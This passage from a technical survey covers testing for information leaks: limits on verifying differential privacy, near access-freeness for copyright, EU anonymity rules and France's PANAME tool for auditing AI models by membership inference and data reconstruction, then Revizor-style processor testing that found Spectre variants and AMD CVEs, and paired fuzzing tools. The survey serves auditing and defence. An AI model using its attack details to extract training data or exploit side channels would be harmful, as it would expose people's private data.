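They first prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a tester needs only r runs per database, and a program that it should reject violates the privacy guarantee on two neighbouring databases, D and D′. An attacker receives r results from the program and wants to know which of the two databases produced them. The attacker runs the program r times on D and gives both batches of results to the tester. If the original results also came from D, the two batches have the same distribution, which is perfect privacy, so the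 tester will probably accept. If they came from D′, the tester will probably reject. The attacker can therefore probably identify the database from only r results. A strong guarantee should make this require very many results, so a guarantee that can be verified with few runs cannot be strong.

No fixed number of runs is enough to test whether a program satisfies pure differential privacy. The proof uses programs with one common output and one extremely rare one. For example, a sound program with ε = 1 might give the rare output once in 1.3 billion runs on the first database and once in 485 million on the second. The ratio of these probabilities is e, which the guarantee allows. A faulty program behaves identically on the first database but gives the rare output only once in about 235 quadrillion runs on the second, so anyone who sees that output from it can be almost certain that the first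 database was in use. A tester who runs each program a million times on each database will almost certainly see only the common output and be unable to tell the programs apart. Since the rare output can be made rarer still, every fixed number of runs fails for some pair of programs.

Approximate differential privacy, in which δ is above zero, does not count sufficiently rare events as violations. It can be checked with finitely many runs, but the number grows at least in proportion to 1/α², where α is the size of error the test can detect, and nearly in proportion to the number of possible outputs. Detecting errors as small as δ requires α to be about the size of δ. With VaultGemma's δ, 1/α² is about 8 × 10¹⁹, and each run would mean training the model again, which took 2,048 of Google's chips. The number of possible outputs, here the number of possible models, is even larger.

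Audits that estimate ε from training experiments reduce the set of outputs to two by recording only whether a chosen membership test flags the model. They can expose a gross violation with a feasible amount of work, but only if the test can detect it.

Gilbert and McMillan also consider a weaker guarantee, suited to random testing, in which the limit must hold for all but a small share γ of randomly drawn pairs of neighbouring databases. They find that a tester who knows nothing about the program can verify a guarantee efficiently only if it allows for failures on both unlikely outputs and unlikely inputs, and δ and γ are not too small. A description of the program helps even if the tester doesn't trust it, because checking a claimed distribution takes fewer runs than estimating an unknown one. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the auditor must accept a weak guarantee or the owner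 must reveal more.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the work

Differential privacy suits secrets such as a diagnosis, where even a few bits of information can do harm. Copyright protects a particular expression but not the ideas in it, so *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed another limit, near access-freeness. It is modelled on American copyright cases, in which a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it.

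The definition compares the deployed model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a work C. One way to obtain a safe model is to remove every item that contains C from the training data and train again, which gives a set of paired models. For a prompt x, the deployed model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C and every set E of possible outputs,

$$p(E \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(E \mid x).$$

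If the safe model would reproduce a long passage with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and k is 20, the deployed model may reproduce it with probability at most 1 in 2⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. Vyas and colleagues also define a version that limits the average of the ratio's logarithm, which gives a similar bound when the logarithm is rarely far from its average.

The formula looks like differential privacy with k in place of ε, but it applies to the model's outputs rather than the model itself. A model whose weights encoded its entire training set would violate differential privacy, but it could still be near access-free if it never produced anything close to a protected work. Near access-freeness is the closer match to a leakage contract for text because it defines permitted behaviour as whatever a model without access to the work would have written, with k bits of leeway.

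Because retraining once for every protected work would be impractical, Vyas and colleagues split the data into two parts so that each work lies in only one, and train a model on each part. For any work, one of the two models was trained without it and can serve as the safe model. Their algorithm then builds the deployed model from both. They demonstrated it on a collection of small images to which they had added many copies of two pictures. An ordinary model reproduced both pictures, and each half-model reproduced one. The method requires knowing where every copy of a work is, which is much harder with text from the web, where people quote and repost.

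If a prompt contains the protected text and asks the model to print it, the deployed model can comply without breaking the limit, because the safe model would comply too. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right result, since nobody blames a word processor when a user pastes a poem into it.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a more serious objection, proving that a model can be near access-free and still enable a user to copy a work verbatim. One reason is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. With k at 20, the leeway over 25 prompts can add up to 500 bits, which may be enough to piece together a short passage that the safe model could not have supplied. Near access-freeness also doesn't guarantee that a single prompt built only from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, won't reproduce the work. Under the formula, if the deployed model is likely to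 produce the work from such a prompt, then either k is large or the safe model has a fair chance of producing it too.

Vyas and colleagues had already said that they do not guarantee protection against infringement in every setting. They leave k and the safe model to be chosen for each application, since a poem contains fewer bits than a photograph. This reasonably answers the complaint that no single k fits every work, but it doesn't solve the problem of many prompts, which would require a limit on everything one user receives.

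### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so a company has good reason to claim that its model is anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board, the body representing Europe's national regulators, issued at the Irish regulator's request, sets out when such a claim holds. For every person whose data went into training, the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, must both be "insignificant".

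The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. These depend on cost, time and available technology, so a model that passes one year could fail the next. Regulators may also expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a firm's employees can use. Output filters can reduce the likelihood of leakage through queries, but not the likelihood of extraction from the weights, because someone who holds the weights can bypass the filters.

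Like the processor researchers, the EDPB treats a model's success against widely known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Its examples include membership inference, regurgitation of training text and reconstruction of records. It asks regulators to look at who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. It also describes the use of techniques such as differential privacy as a crucial point to check, though no single measure is decisive.

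A model can satisfy differential privacy and still fail this standard. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, so it would not stop the model from learning personal data that recur in thousands of sequences. Conversely, a training procedure might exceed a declared ε of 0.1 by a margin that only thousands of training runs could reveal, even though nobody with reasonable means could extract anything from the model.

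The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", so no measured rate of leakage clearly meets or fails the standard. Blatant cases are easier to judge. The standard has to hold for each person, so anyone who can easily and repeatedly obtain one private individual's details from a model has strong evidence against a claim of anonymity. Even then, the opinion does not require a comparison with a model trained without that individual's data, which would help to separate a leak from a lucky guess.

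### The French auditing tool

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, has turned the opinion into practical guidance and software. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives providers a method for deciding whether the GDPR applies to their models. For the tests themselves, CNIL began the PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) project in June 2025. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) lists the project's partners as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital-regulation unit PEReN and a privacy research project led by the research institute Inria.

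CNIL explained why the software was needed in *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to try it. Researchers had published many attacks, but mostly as experimental code that took a lot of work to adapt, and no common framework existed for writing such tests. The application form shows how much the tests depend on access to the model. In it, CNIL asked whether companies could let the software read internal values, such as the model's raw scores or training error, as well as its outputs, and whether they could supply "shadow models", stand-ins for the model under test that some attacks require.

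The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. About thirty companies had tried it beforehand, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. PANAME runs attacks such as membership inference and data reconstruction, with or without access to a model's internals. It covers the audit from connecting to the model, which it can do through interfaces like OpenAI's, to writing the report. The partners caution that a clean result cannot rule out leakage. They plan a scientific challenge soon and a workshop in early 2027.

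PANAME makes audits easier to compare, but it does not make the legal standard more exact, because the opinion contains no figure against which to judge PANAME's risk measurements.

### Promises about what goes into training

Providers generally promise more about what data goes into their models than about what comes out. Many tell business customers that they will not train on those customers' data by default. If a provider keeps this promise, nothing a customer typed can affect the trained model, which is noninterference for that data with no allowance for ε. Any reliable trace of the data in a later model would therefore show that the provider had broken the promise, unless the text had reached the training set by another route, such as a public web page.

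Statements about filtering are much less precise. Google reports that it removed "certain personal information or other sensitive data" from VaultGemma's training text. Even if the model printed somebody's home address, the statement could still be true, because Google does not say which information it removed.

The statements therefore differ both in how exactly they define a violation and in who could detect one.

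| Statement | A result that would violate it | Who could obtain that result |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with stated ε and δ | A membership test that reliably exceeds the limit | Someone who controls training, or at least can plant records in the data |
| Near access-freeness with a stated k | An output more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model | Someone who can compute output probabilities for both models |
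| Anonymity under the EDPB opinion | Easy, repeatable extraction of one person's data; the line for weaker leaks is undefined | In blatant cases, anyone who can query the model |
| A promise not to train on a customer's data | A reliable trace of text that only the provider received | The customer |
| A statement that "certain" personal data was filtered out | None, unless the provider says which data | Nobody |

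## Random paired tests of commercial processors

A leakage contract for a processor can be written as a program, so a tester can search for violations automatically. *Revizor* expresses several contracts as programs that compute the contract trace of any test, and uses them to look for leaks in Intel chips. Much of the later work builds on the paper's tool, also called Revizor.

### One round of testing

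Each round begins with a random program. Purely random instructions would often crash, so the generator first lays out a few blocks of code, joined by jumps that only lead forward. It fills the blocks with random instructions, confines their memory accesses to a small reserved area, and alters any division that might divide by zero. The first programs have eight instructions. Because no jump leads backward, every program finishes, but Revizor cannot find leaks that need a loop.

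Revizor then generates at least 50 random inputs for the program. Each input sets the starting values of the registers and the reserved memory. Inputs drawn from the full range of values would rarely have matching contract traces, so Revizor uses only four registers, one or two 4,096-byte pages of memory, and, at first, a very small range of values.

Next, an emulator (software that imitates the processor) runs the program on every input and records the contract traces. If the contract allows leaks from wrongly guessed branches, the emulator saves its state at each branch and follows the wrong path for up to 250 instructions. It records the addresses on that path, then returns to the saved state.

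The real chip runs the same program on the same inputs. Before each run, Revizor fills the chip's fastest data cache with its own data. The program's memory accesses push some of that data out, and Revizor lists which of the cache's 64 sections have changed, which gives the hardware trace. Attackers use the same technique, known as Prime+Probe, but Revizor has much better conditions because it runs with interrupts switched off and reads the chip's own counter of cache misses, which gives steadier results than a clock.

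Finally, Revizor groups the inputs by contract trace and compares the hardware traces within each group. Microsoft's *Trace Analysis*, a page of the tool's documentation, gives an example with four inputs.

| Input | Contract trace | Hardware trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | X |
| 1 | A | X |
| 2 | B | Y |
| 3 | A | Z |

Input 2 cannot reveal a violation because there is no other input to compare it with. Under the contract, an observer should not be able to distinguish the other three, but input 3 left the cache in a different state. Inputs 0 and 3 therefore form a counterexample.

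This procedure needs no model of the chip's internals because it never predicts what the cache should contain. It uses the contract only to group inputs, then compares the chip's behaviour across the inputs in each group.

"Black box" describes what the tester knows about the design, but the tester still needs full control of the machine. According to Microsoft's *General FAQ*, Revizor requires administrator rights, loads part of itself into the operating system, and doesn't work inside a virtual machine. Someone who rents only a virtual machine from a cloud company could not use Revizor to audit the processor it runs on.

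### Leftover state and noise

Both runs in a comparison should start from the same hidden state, but testers can't set that state directly on a commercial chip. Each run changes the branch predictors for the next. Revizor uses this to prepare the predictors by running all of a program's inputs in a fixed order, which the researchers call priming. They don't know what state it produces, but they can reproduce that state by repeating the sequence.

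Priming can make two inputs produce different hardware traces only because they started from different hidden states. Suppose the inputs in positions 100 and 200 have equal contract traces but different hardware traces. To check whether position caused the difference, Revizor repeats the sequence with the second input in position 100, and again with the first input in position 200. If the two inputs produce the same hardware trace whenever they occupy the same position, Revizor attributes the difference to position and discards the result. Otherwise it reports a violation.

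Noise can also make equal runs look different. In the original experiments, Revizor measured each input 50 times, dropped any trace that appeared only once, and merged the rest. It also treated two merged traces as equal if one contained every entry in the other, because a missing entry usually meant that the chip had speculated differently between runs. The researchers checked several such cases by hand and found no real leak. In principle, though, this rule could hide a leak in which the secret affects only whether a memory access happens.

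Once a violation has passed these checks, Revizor shrinks the test case so that a person can understand it. It looks for the shortest sequence of inputs that still produces the violation, then removes instructions from the program one at a time. Finally, it inserts barriers against speculation, starting from the end of the program, and keeps each one that does not stop the violation. The leak is in the part of the program left without barriers. One program shrank from 14 instructions to six, not counting the barriers.

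### Two Intel chips, eight targets

The researchers tested two Intel processors, a Skylake and a Coffee Lake. They defined eight targets, each a combination of a chip, its security patches, the instructions allowed in the tests and the attacker's abilities. They tested a target against a contract for 24 hours or until the first violation. After a violation, they loosened the contract to permit that kind of leak, so any further violation had to come from something else.

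Two of the leaks were types of Spectre, V1 and V4. In V1, the chip guesses a branch wrongly. In V4, it reads from memory before an earlier write to the same address has finished, and briefly uses the old value. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) leaks data left in the chip's internal buffers, and the violation called load value injection (LVI) was a known weakness of the hardware patch against MDS. The researchers triggered MDS and LVI by making the chip run "assists", internal routines for complicated operations.

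| Target | Chip | Instructions | Result when the contract forbids all speculative leaks | Result when it permits Spectre V1 and V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skylake | Arithmetic | No violation | No violation |
| 2 | Skylake | Arithmetic, memory | Spectre V4 | No violation |
| 3 | Skylake | Arithmetic, memory, division | Spectre V4 | New variant of V4 |
| 4 | Skylake, V4 patch | Arithmetic, memory, division | No violation | No violation |
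| 5 | Skylake, V4 patch | Arithmetic, memory, branches | Spectre V1 | No violation |
| 6 | Skylake, V4 patch | Arithmetic, memory, branches, division | Spectre V1 | New variant of V1 |
| 7 | Skylake, V4 patch, assists | Arithmetic, memory | MDS | MDS |
| 8 | Coffee Lake, assists | Arithmetic, memory | LVI | LVI |

A target that had passed a stricter contract was not tested against looser ones, so the "no violation" entries in the last column are inferred from earlier results. Target 1 showed no violations, so a day of noisy measurements produced no false alarms.

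Both new variants involve division, which takes longer for some numbers than for others. After a wrong prediction, the chip may perform a memory access that depends on the result of a division. The access happens, and changes the cache, only if the division finishes before the chip detects the wrong prediction. An observer who sees only the cache can therefore learn something about how long the division took, which the contract does not permit. Existing defences block these variants, so the researchers did not report them to Intel.

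Revizor also used a contract to test an assumption behind two published tools and defences, that a write leaves the cache unchanged until the chip has confirmed that the write should happen. It found a violation on Coffee Lake but none on Skylake.

Revizor found all four known types when the contract forbade every speculative leak. Over ten repetitions, it took an average of about 5 minutes to find V1, 6 for MDS, 8 for LVI and 73 for V4. When the contract permitted V1 leaks, the search for V4 took longer, at 141 minutes, partly because the emulator had more paths to follow.

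These times seem short given the number of possible programs. According to the researchers, this is because a leak in the hardware shows up in many programs, and the tester has to find only one of them. When they supplied a program already known to leak, they needed an average of between 2 and 62 random inputs to detect the leak, depending on which leak it was.

The explanation holds for leaks that many programs can trigger, but it offers little reassurance about rare ones. The researchers saw the two division variants too rarely to measure an average detection time. They also tested target 2 for 24 hours against the contract that permits V4 leaks and found no violation, but an anonymous reviewer who repeated the experiment found one. It was a new variant of V4, in which two successive reads from one address briefly return different values. Intel's existing patch blocks it.

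### Fewer wasted tests

Most random tests cannot reveal a speculative leak. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* reports that the chip mispredicted in only 13% of them, and that the misprediction affected the cache in only 7%. Fewer than 6% of the inputs had a partner with the same contract trace. Overall, fewer than one in 200 combinations of program and input could have exposed a leak.

The emulator is the slowest step, so the researchers added two filters ahead of it. One reads the chip's performance counters and drops any test in which the chip never speculated incorrectly. The other runs a second copy of the program with a barrier after every instruction. If this copy leaves the cache in the same state as the original, speculation had no visible effect and the filter drops the test.

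To produce matching inputs more reliably, they had the emulator track which starting values could change without affecting the contract trace. This raised the share of usable inputs to over 99%. It more than doubled the time per test, but in 100,000 programs, the number of Spectre V1 violations found rose from 272 to 1,577, and the number of V4 violations from none to 15.

Scam-V, a similar tool for ARM processors, finds matching inputs by symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that give equal contract traces. The researchers built a version for Intel's instruction set. It took about 22 seconds to produce 100 inputs, while tracking took about 15 milliseconds. Tracking is less precise because it leaves alone any value that might affect the trace, even if some changes to that value would leave the trace the same.

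Together, the improvements made detection 10 to 50 times faster for leaks that the older version could find. A campaign of 130 million test executions per chip took 16 hours, and the researchers estimate that it would previously have taken over two months. They tested three Intel processors and one from AMD and found two new leaks. In the first, all four chips could read past the end of a string while comparing it with another. In the second, the Intel chips sometimes predicted that the upper half of a number was zero and began a division before the real value was available.

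However, the filters would reject a test that exposed the toy processor's slow division, because that leak involves no wrong guess. The campaign also missed two known speculative leaks, even though its programs contained all the necessary instructions. Those leaks require a branch predictor trained on varied code, but Revizor runs the same short program many times.

### Virtual machines, kernels and processes

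Earlier versions of Revizor ran each test entirely inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended the tool to test the boundaries between programs. Cloud companies depend on these boundaries because customers who don't trust each other may share a chip.

Each test contains a victim and an attacker. A template fixes the instructions that pass control between them, such as those that enter a virtual machine, and the generator adds random code around them. The contract allows the attacker to learn which addresses the victim uses and which path its code takes, but not the values it handles. The tool therefore changes the victim's data while keeping the attacker's data and the victim's contract trace the same, and it counts any difference in the attacker's measurements as a violation.

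Oleksenko and colleagues tested three Intel and three AMD processors for leaks from a host system to a virtual machine, between virtual machines, from the kernel to an ordinary process, and between processes. They ran 304 campaigns over 88 machine-days, testing almost 30 million programs and taking over 20 billion measurements. They found all six known leaks that could occur in their setup, and four new ones. They reported the new leaks to the manufacturers in June 2024, and AMD assigned each a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

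| Number | What leaked | Chips affected | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36357 | Another virtual machine's memory, one bit at a time, if it was in the cache | AMD Zen 4 | Mitigation |
| CVE-2024-36350 | Recently stored values, including the kernel's | AMD Zen 4 | Mitigation |
| CVE-2024-36349 | A register that usually holds the processor's ID | AMD Zen 1 and all three Intel chips | No fix planned |
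| CVE-2024-36348 | Part of a register that holds processor settings | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 4 | No fix planned |

AMD does not consider the information in the last two cases sensitive, but both findings contradicted an AMD white paper, which had stated that AMD's processors did not leak registers in this way. Intel had already documented that its own chips leak the processor's ID. For the leak between virtual machines, Oleksenko and colleagues showed the violation and its consequences but did not know the cause when they wrote the paper.

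The tool could also test patches, and it showed that an early Linux patch for a division leak did not work. The Linux developers had nearly adopted that patch but replaced it after other experts criticized it. The tool also found further violations on the Zen 1 chip, but AMD could not reproduce them on an equivalent machine, and the investigation stopped there.

When Oleksenko and colleagues repeated the successful campaigns with different random seeds, 4% of the repetitions missed the violation. A single campaign can therefore miss a leak that the same setup found with another seed.

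### From equal traces to equal distributions

Switching between virtual machines runs microcode, internal routines that the manufacturer does not disclose. These routines could make the same input produce different hardware traces on repeated runs. Oleksenko and colleagues therefore measured each input many times and tested whether the traces from two inputs came from the same distribution, rather than whether two individual traces were equal.

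Traces have no natural order, so an average would mean nothing. The tool counts how often each trace occurs and compares the counts with a chi-squared (χ²) statistic. For a trace t, let O₁(t) and O₂(t) be its counts for the two inputs and E(t) their average. Then

$$\chi^2 = \sum_t \frac{(O_1(t)-E(t))^2 + (O_2(t)-E(t))^2}{E(t)}.$$

Microsoft's documentation works through two examples with ten measurements per input. In one, the first input gives trace X eight times and a noisy version, X′, twice. The second gives X seven times and X′ three times. The averages are 7.5 and 2.5, and every count is 0.5 away from its average, so

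$$\chi^2 = \frac{0.25+0.25}{7.5} + \frac{0.25+0.25}{2.5} \approx 0.267.$$

Dividing by N = 10 gives about 0.027. This is below the tool's default cut-off of 0.05, so the tool treats the inputs as equal.

In the other example, both inputs give X five times and X′ once, but the first gives Y four times where the second gives Z four times. X and X′ contribute nothing. Y and Z each have an average of 2 and contribute 4, so χ² is 8 and χ²/N is 0.8. The tool reports a difference. (The documentation describes N as the total sample size, but both examples divide by the size of one sample.)

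The cut-off of 0.05 applies to χ²/N and sets a minimum size for the difference between two distributions. It is not a p-value, which would be about 0.6 for the first example under an ordinary chi-squared test. If one input gave X 75% of the time and the other 65%, with X′ making up the rest, χ²/N would settle near 0.024. The tool would accept these inputs as equal however many measurements it took, although an ordinary test on a large sample would detect the difference.

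In small samples, χ²/N often exceeds the 0.05 cut-off by chance. Suppose two inputs both give X 70% of the time and X′ 30%. With 15 measurements of each, χ²/N exceeds the cut-off in about 37% of comparisons. With 320 of each, it does so in about one in 16,000 comparisons.

The tool therefore increases the sample in stages. It starts with 15 measurements per input and moves on if it finds no difference. Otherwise, it repeats the comparison with 40, 160 and 320 measurements, and reports a violation only if the difference persists throughout. On known leaks, this was about ten times faster than using the largest sample every time. However, the tool can miss a real leak if the first 15 measurements happen to look alike.

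The entire evaluation produced only two false positives, both during unusually strong bursts of noise. A burst can affect many measurements in a row, which violates the chi-squared test's assumption of independence. The method also relies on the same few traces recurring, but a language model's replies may not repeat in this way.

### What the tester chooses to observe

A test can only find leaks that appear in its traces. *AMuLeT* shows how much the choice of what to record matters, because it applies the method to simulated processors, where the tester can observe anything. Chip designers use such simulators to try out ideas long before building a chip.

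The researchers compared several kinds of trace on a simulated processor with no protection against Spectre. The default trace recorded the final contents of the data cache and of a small store of recent address translations. It exposed about 80% of the violating tests found by any trace, at 580 tests per second. An ordered list of every memory access exposed 92%, but at 67 tests per second, and a realistic attacker might not be able to exploit all the additional violations. The final state of the branch predictor exposed 7%. More detailed traces were slower mainly because they depended more on leftover state, so the tool had to recheck more suspected violations.

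The researchers used the default trace to test four proposed defences against Spectre and found three known and six previously unknown flaws within three hours. One defence, SpecLFB, contained an undocumented shortcut that left the first speculative read unprotected. Nobody can shrink the cache of a finished chip, but the researchers could shrink the simulated cache and other shared parts to make short programs more likely to compete for them. Some flaws appeared only after this change.

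### Learning a contract from its violations

Manufacturers rarely supply a complete contract, so researchers have tried to derive one from tests. Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues (2023), in *Speculation at Fault*, did this by hand for exceptions, the events that interrupt a program when an instruction fails. They started with a minimal contract, searched for counterexamples, amended the contract to account for them, and repeated this until they found no more. They discovered that an AMD chip dividing by zero could briefly return a result that depended on an earlier division.

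*Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Marinaro and colleagues, 2026) presents MALCOS, a tool that automates the process. It uses Revizor to test Intel chips and Scam-V to test ARM chips. The paper's example is a processor that saves space by keeping all registers that contain zero in one physical place, which an attacker can detect.

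MALCOS starts with an empty contract, under which all inputs should look alike to an attacker. Suppose the tester finds a program that copies a number from one register to another, and an attacker can tell whether the number is 0 or 1. That pair of inputs is a counterexample to the contract. The attacker cannot tell 1 from 2, so that pair is a positive example, which the contract should not separate. A solver then looks for a clause that separates the first pair but not the second. A clause that exposed every copied number would separate both, so MALCOS chooses one that exposes the number only if it is zero. It adds this clause to the contract and tests again. When the tests find no more counterexamples, MALCOS removes any clauses that the existing counterexamples don't require.

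Moreno Sánchez and colleagues first tried MALCOS on five simulated targets whose contracts they knew. They measured what share of the pairs separated by the learned contract an attacker could actually tell apart. This share, called precision, was 100% in every case except one on the Intel version, where it was 79%. Without the step that removes unnecessary clauses, precision on the Intel version would have been between 13% and 70%.

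Moreno Sánchez and colleagues then applied MALCOS to four Intel and two ARM processors. The Intel campaigns took about 20 hours per chip and produced clauses for memory addresses, branches, repeated string operations and division by zero. As the calculation for the toy processor showed, division by zero would be extremely rare if the tool drew 32-bit numbers uniformly, so they deliberately narrowed the range of inputs to make zeros common. This works well when the tester already suspects which values are special.

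A sound contract would normally cover every leak in the chip. Moreno Sánchez and colleagues claim only "bounded" soundness, which means that the contract covers every leak their tests detected. They also report a soundness score of 100% on the simulated targets, meaning that the learned contract separated every distinguishable pair in a new set of random tests. This shows that the contract works beyond the examples used to build it, but the new tests came from the same generators and could miss the same leaks.

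On the Cortex-A53, an older ARM chip, reading from memory can reveal the data's position within a cache line, the block that the cache stores as a unit. MALCOS did not observe this leak on the Cortex-A72 or A76. Those chips may not have it, or the tests may have missed it.

Unlike a manufacturer's promise, a learned contract permits whatever leaks the tests found, however serious, so the chip's agreement with it doesn't show that those leaks are acceptable. Programmers can use the contract to avoid known leaks, and testers can check later versions of the chip against it for new ones.

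### What a clean campaign can miss

The original Revizor observed only one cache, and only after the program had finished, so it could not detect the order of memory accesses or leaks through other shared parts of the chip. The researchers argued that all speculative leaks known at the time could show up in this cache, but acknowledged that future ones might not. They left out some instructions that the emulator handled incorrectly, because these would have caused false alarms.

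The rule that dropped traces seen only once could also hide real leaks. The researchers adopted it because a person had to investigate every report, and such rare traces were hard to reproduce. They preferred to investigate leaks that stood out clearly from the noise.

The tester also cannot measure how much of a black-box chip the tests have exercised. Revizor instead counts the patterns of neighbouring instructions it has tried, such as a write followed by a read from the same address. Once it has covered each pattern individually, it generates longer programs to cover combinations of patterns. These patterns often, but not always, cause the chip to speculate, so covering them all does not show that the tests reached the relevant parts of the chip.

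Violations still require human judgement because, as Hofmann and colleagues note, a counterexample may or may not be a practical vulnerability. Microsoft leaves that decision to manual analysis. In the AMuLeT project, finding the cause of one violation took from a few hours to a few days. A single flaw can also produce many violations. The researchers repaired the simulated design when the fix was easy, then reran the tests to see which violations disappeared. Otherwise, they loosened the contract to permit the leak, or wrote a script to recognise its typical pattern, and examined the remaining violations.

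## Paired fuzzing of ordinary software, where the leak is in the output

A processor that satisfies its leakage contract protects a secret only if the program it runs keeps that secret out of the contract trace. Software testers can check the program by fuzzing too. An ordinary fuzzer runs a program on random inputs and watches for crashes. A single run can reveal a crash but generally not a leak, and Kinder argued in *Hypertesting* (2015) that testers needed automated tools for properties, such as noninterference, that take more than one run to refute. Several such tools now exist, some for finding timing leaks and others for finding secrets in what the program prints or returns.

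### Two copies of one program

*ct-fuzz* (He, Emmi and Ciocarlie, 2019) finds timing leaks in cryptographic code. The tester marks each input as public or secret. ct-fuzz uses the fuzzer's random bytes to fill every public input once and every secret input twice, which gives two runs with the same public data and usually different secrets. It then splits the running program into two copies that start with identical memory, and gives each copy one set of secrets. If the copies behave differently, ct-fuzz deliberately crashes the program, so an unmodified fuzzer records the leak like any other crash.

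ct-fuzz adds code to the program to record which way each branch goes and which address each memory access uses, rather than measuring time. This record is essentially the contract trace of constant-time programming. ct-fuzz tests whether the secret changes that trace, whereas Revizor tests whether a chip leaks more than the trace. In a second mode, ct-fuzz records only whether each access would find its data in a simulated cache.

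He and colleagues tried the tool on 26 ciphers from an earlier study of timing leaks. It flagged all 26 in the first mode, most in under half a second, and 22 in the second mode. The other four use lookup tables that each fit in one block of the cache, so the cache doesn't reveal which entry the program read. ct-fuzz also flagged two of 13 functions from open-source libraries, both implementations of the AES cipher. In an old version of another AES implementation, it found a leak where changing one byte of the key turned a cache hit into a miss. It found no leak after the developers' fix.

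### Reading the secret in the reply

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, leaked data through the server's output. A client could send a server a short text along with its length, and the server would send the text back. The faulty version did not check the length, so a client that overstated it also received whatever lay next in the server's memory, which could include passwords.

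*Finding Information Leaks with Information Flow Fuzzing* (Gruner, Brust and Zeller, 2025) presents FlowFuzz, a tool for detecting such leaks. The tester chooses a secret and writes a function that alters it. FlowFuzz runs the program twice on the same input, altering the secret between runs, and raises an alarm if the output changes. For Heartbleed, the secret is the server's memory, which FlowFuzz overwrites with a constant. In the paper's example, a request contains 14 characters but its stated length is 20. The reply ends in six a's in one run and six b's in the other, so those six characters must have come from memory.

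Some changes in output are legitimate. If a user's password changes, the login page should start rejecting the old one. FlowFuzz would report this as a leak, so Gruner and colleagues advise testers to choose alterations carefully. Testers can replace a stored password that doesn't match the user's entry with another that doesn't match either, and the reply should stay the same. Processor testers similarly pick inputs with equal contract traces. In the login example, the contract lets the user learn whether the password matched, and it didn't match in either run.

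*Hyperfuzzing* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2023) presents LeakFuzzer, which runs each input once and pairs the runs afterwards. It stores short fingerprints of each run's public input, secret input and output. Two entries with the same public input but different outputs suggest a leak. Pairing afterwards reduces the number of runs, since four secrets make six pairs but need only four runs. Like Oleksenko and colleagues' work on virtual machines, LeakFuzzer checks for noninterference, but it compares outputs instead of cache traces. It tracks which branches each input reaches and builds new tests from inputs that reached new code.

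LeakFuzzer reruns each suspicious input 100 times before reporting a leak, and discards the input if the output ever varies. This prevents false alarms from programs that behave randomly, but it also hides leaks that appear only some of the time. An input that gives a different output in 5% of runs has about a 0.6% chance of passing all 100, so inputs to a chatbot that draws its tokens at random would almost always be discarded.

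All these tools use some information about the program's internals, at least to choose their tests, but the comparison itself doesn't require any. Gruner and colleagues cite Privacy Oracle, a 2008 tool that treated applications as black boxes. It changed the user information going in and looked for changes in the network traffic coming out.

### Which pairs are worth running

Random inputs can miss a leak that requires a particular combination of paths. Testers often measure how much of the code their tests have reached, but this doesn't show whether they have compared the right runs. *Hypertesting of Programs* (Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella, 2024) therefore defines coverage for pairs of runs.

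In their example, a program has a secret key and a public log, and four different instructions can set the log's value. Each of two runs may end with any of the four, which gives 16 combinations. Two of the instructions always write the number 5, so comparing a run that used one with a run that used the other can't reveal anything. Some other combinations cannot occur when both runs start with the same public data. Pasqua and colleagues also remove mirror images, which leaves four combinations worth testing. Computing the full set of useful combinations is impossible in general, so their tools use an approximation that includes some useless ones.

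HyperFuzz and HyperEvo are two tools that test Java programs for leaks. HyperFuzz generates pairs at random. HyperEvo measures how close each pair came to a combination it has not yet covered, then alters and recombines the most promising pairs. Each tool could call the program 2,000 times. HyperFuzz missed two leaks that HyperEvo found, and in those two programs it had covered only 67% and 62% of the combinations. The rest required particular secret values that HyperFuzz did not generate at random.

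Fuzzing must cover a combination to find a leak there, but it can still miss the leak if the values used happen to give equal outputs. The measure also requires the source code, so for a commercial chip Revizor can only count patterns of instructions in its own tests.

### Leaks found and false alarms

| Tool | What it observes | Tried on | Leaks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ct-fuzz | Branches and memory addresses, or simulated cache hits | 26 benchmark ciphers and 13 library functions | Flagged 26 and 2 | Rate not measured |
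| LeakFuzzer | Output, and branches reached | 10 C and C++ programs with known leaks | All 10, each in 40% to 100% of runs | Rate not measured |
| FlowFuzz | Output, branches reached and stored values | 10 known leaks in C programs | All 10, in every run | Rate not measured |
| HyperFuzz | Output | 34 small Java programs, 14 with leaks | 12 of 14 | None in 20 safe programs |
| HyperEvo | Output and path through the code | The same 34 programs | 14 of 14 | None in 20 safe programs |

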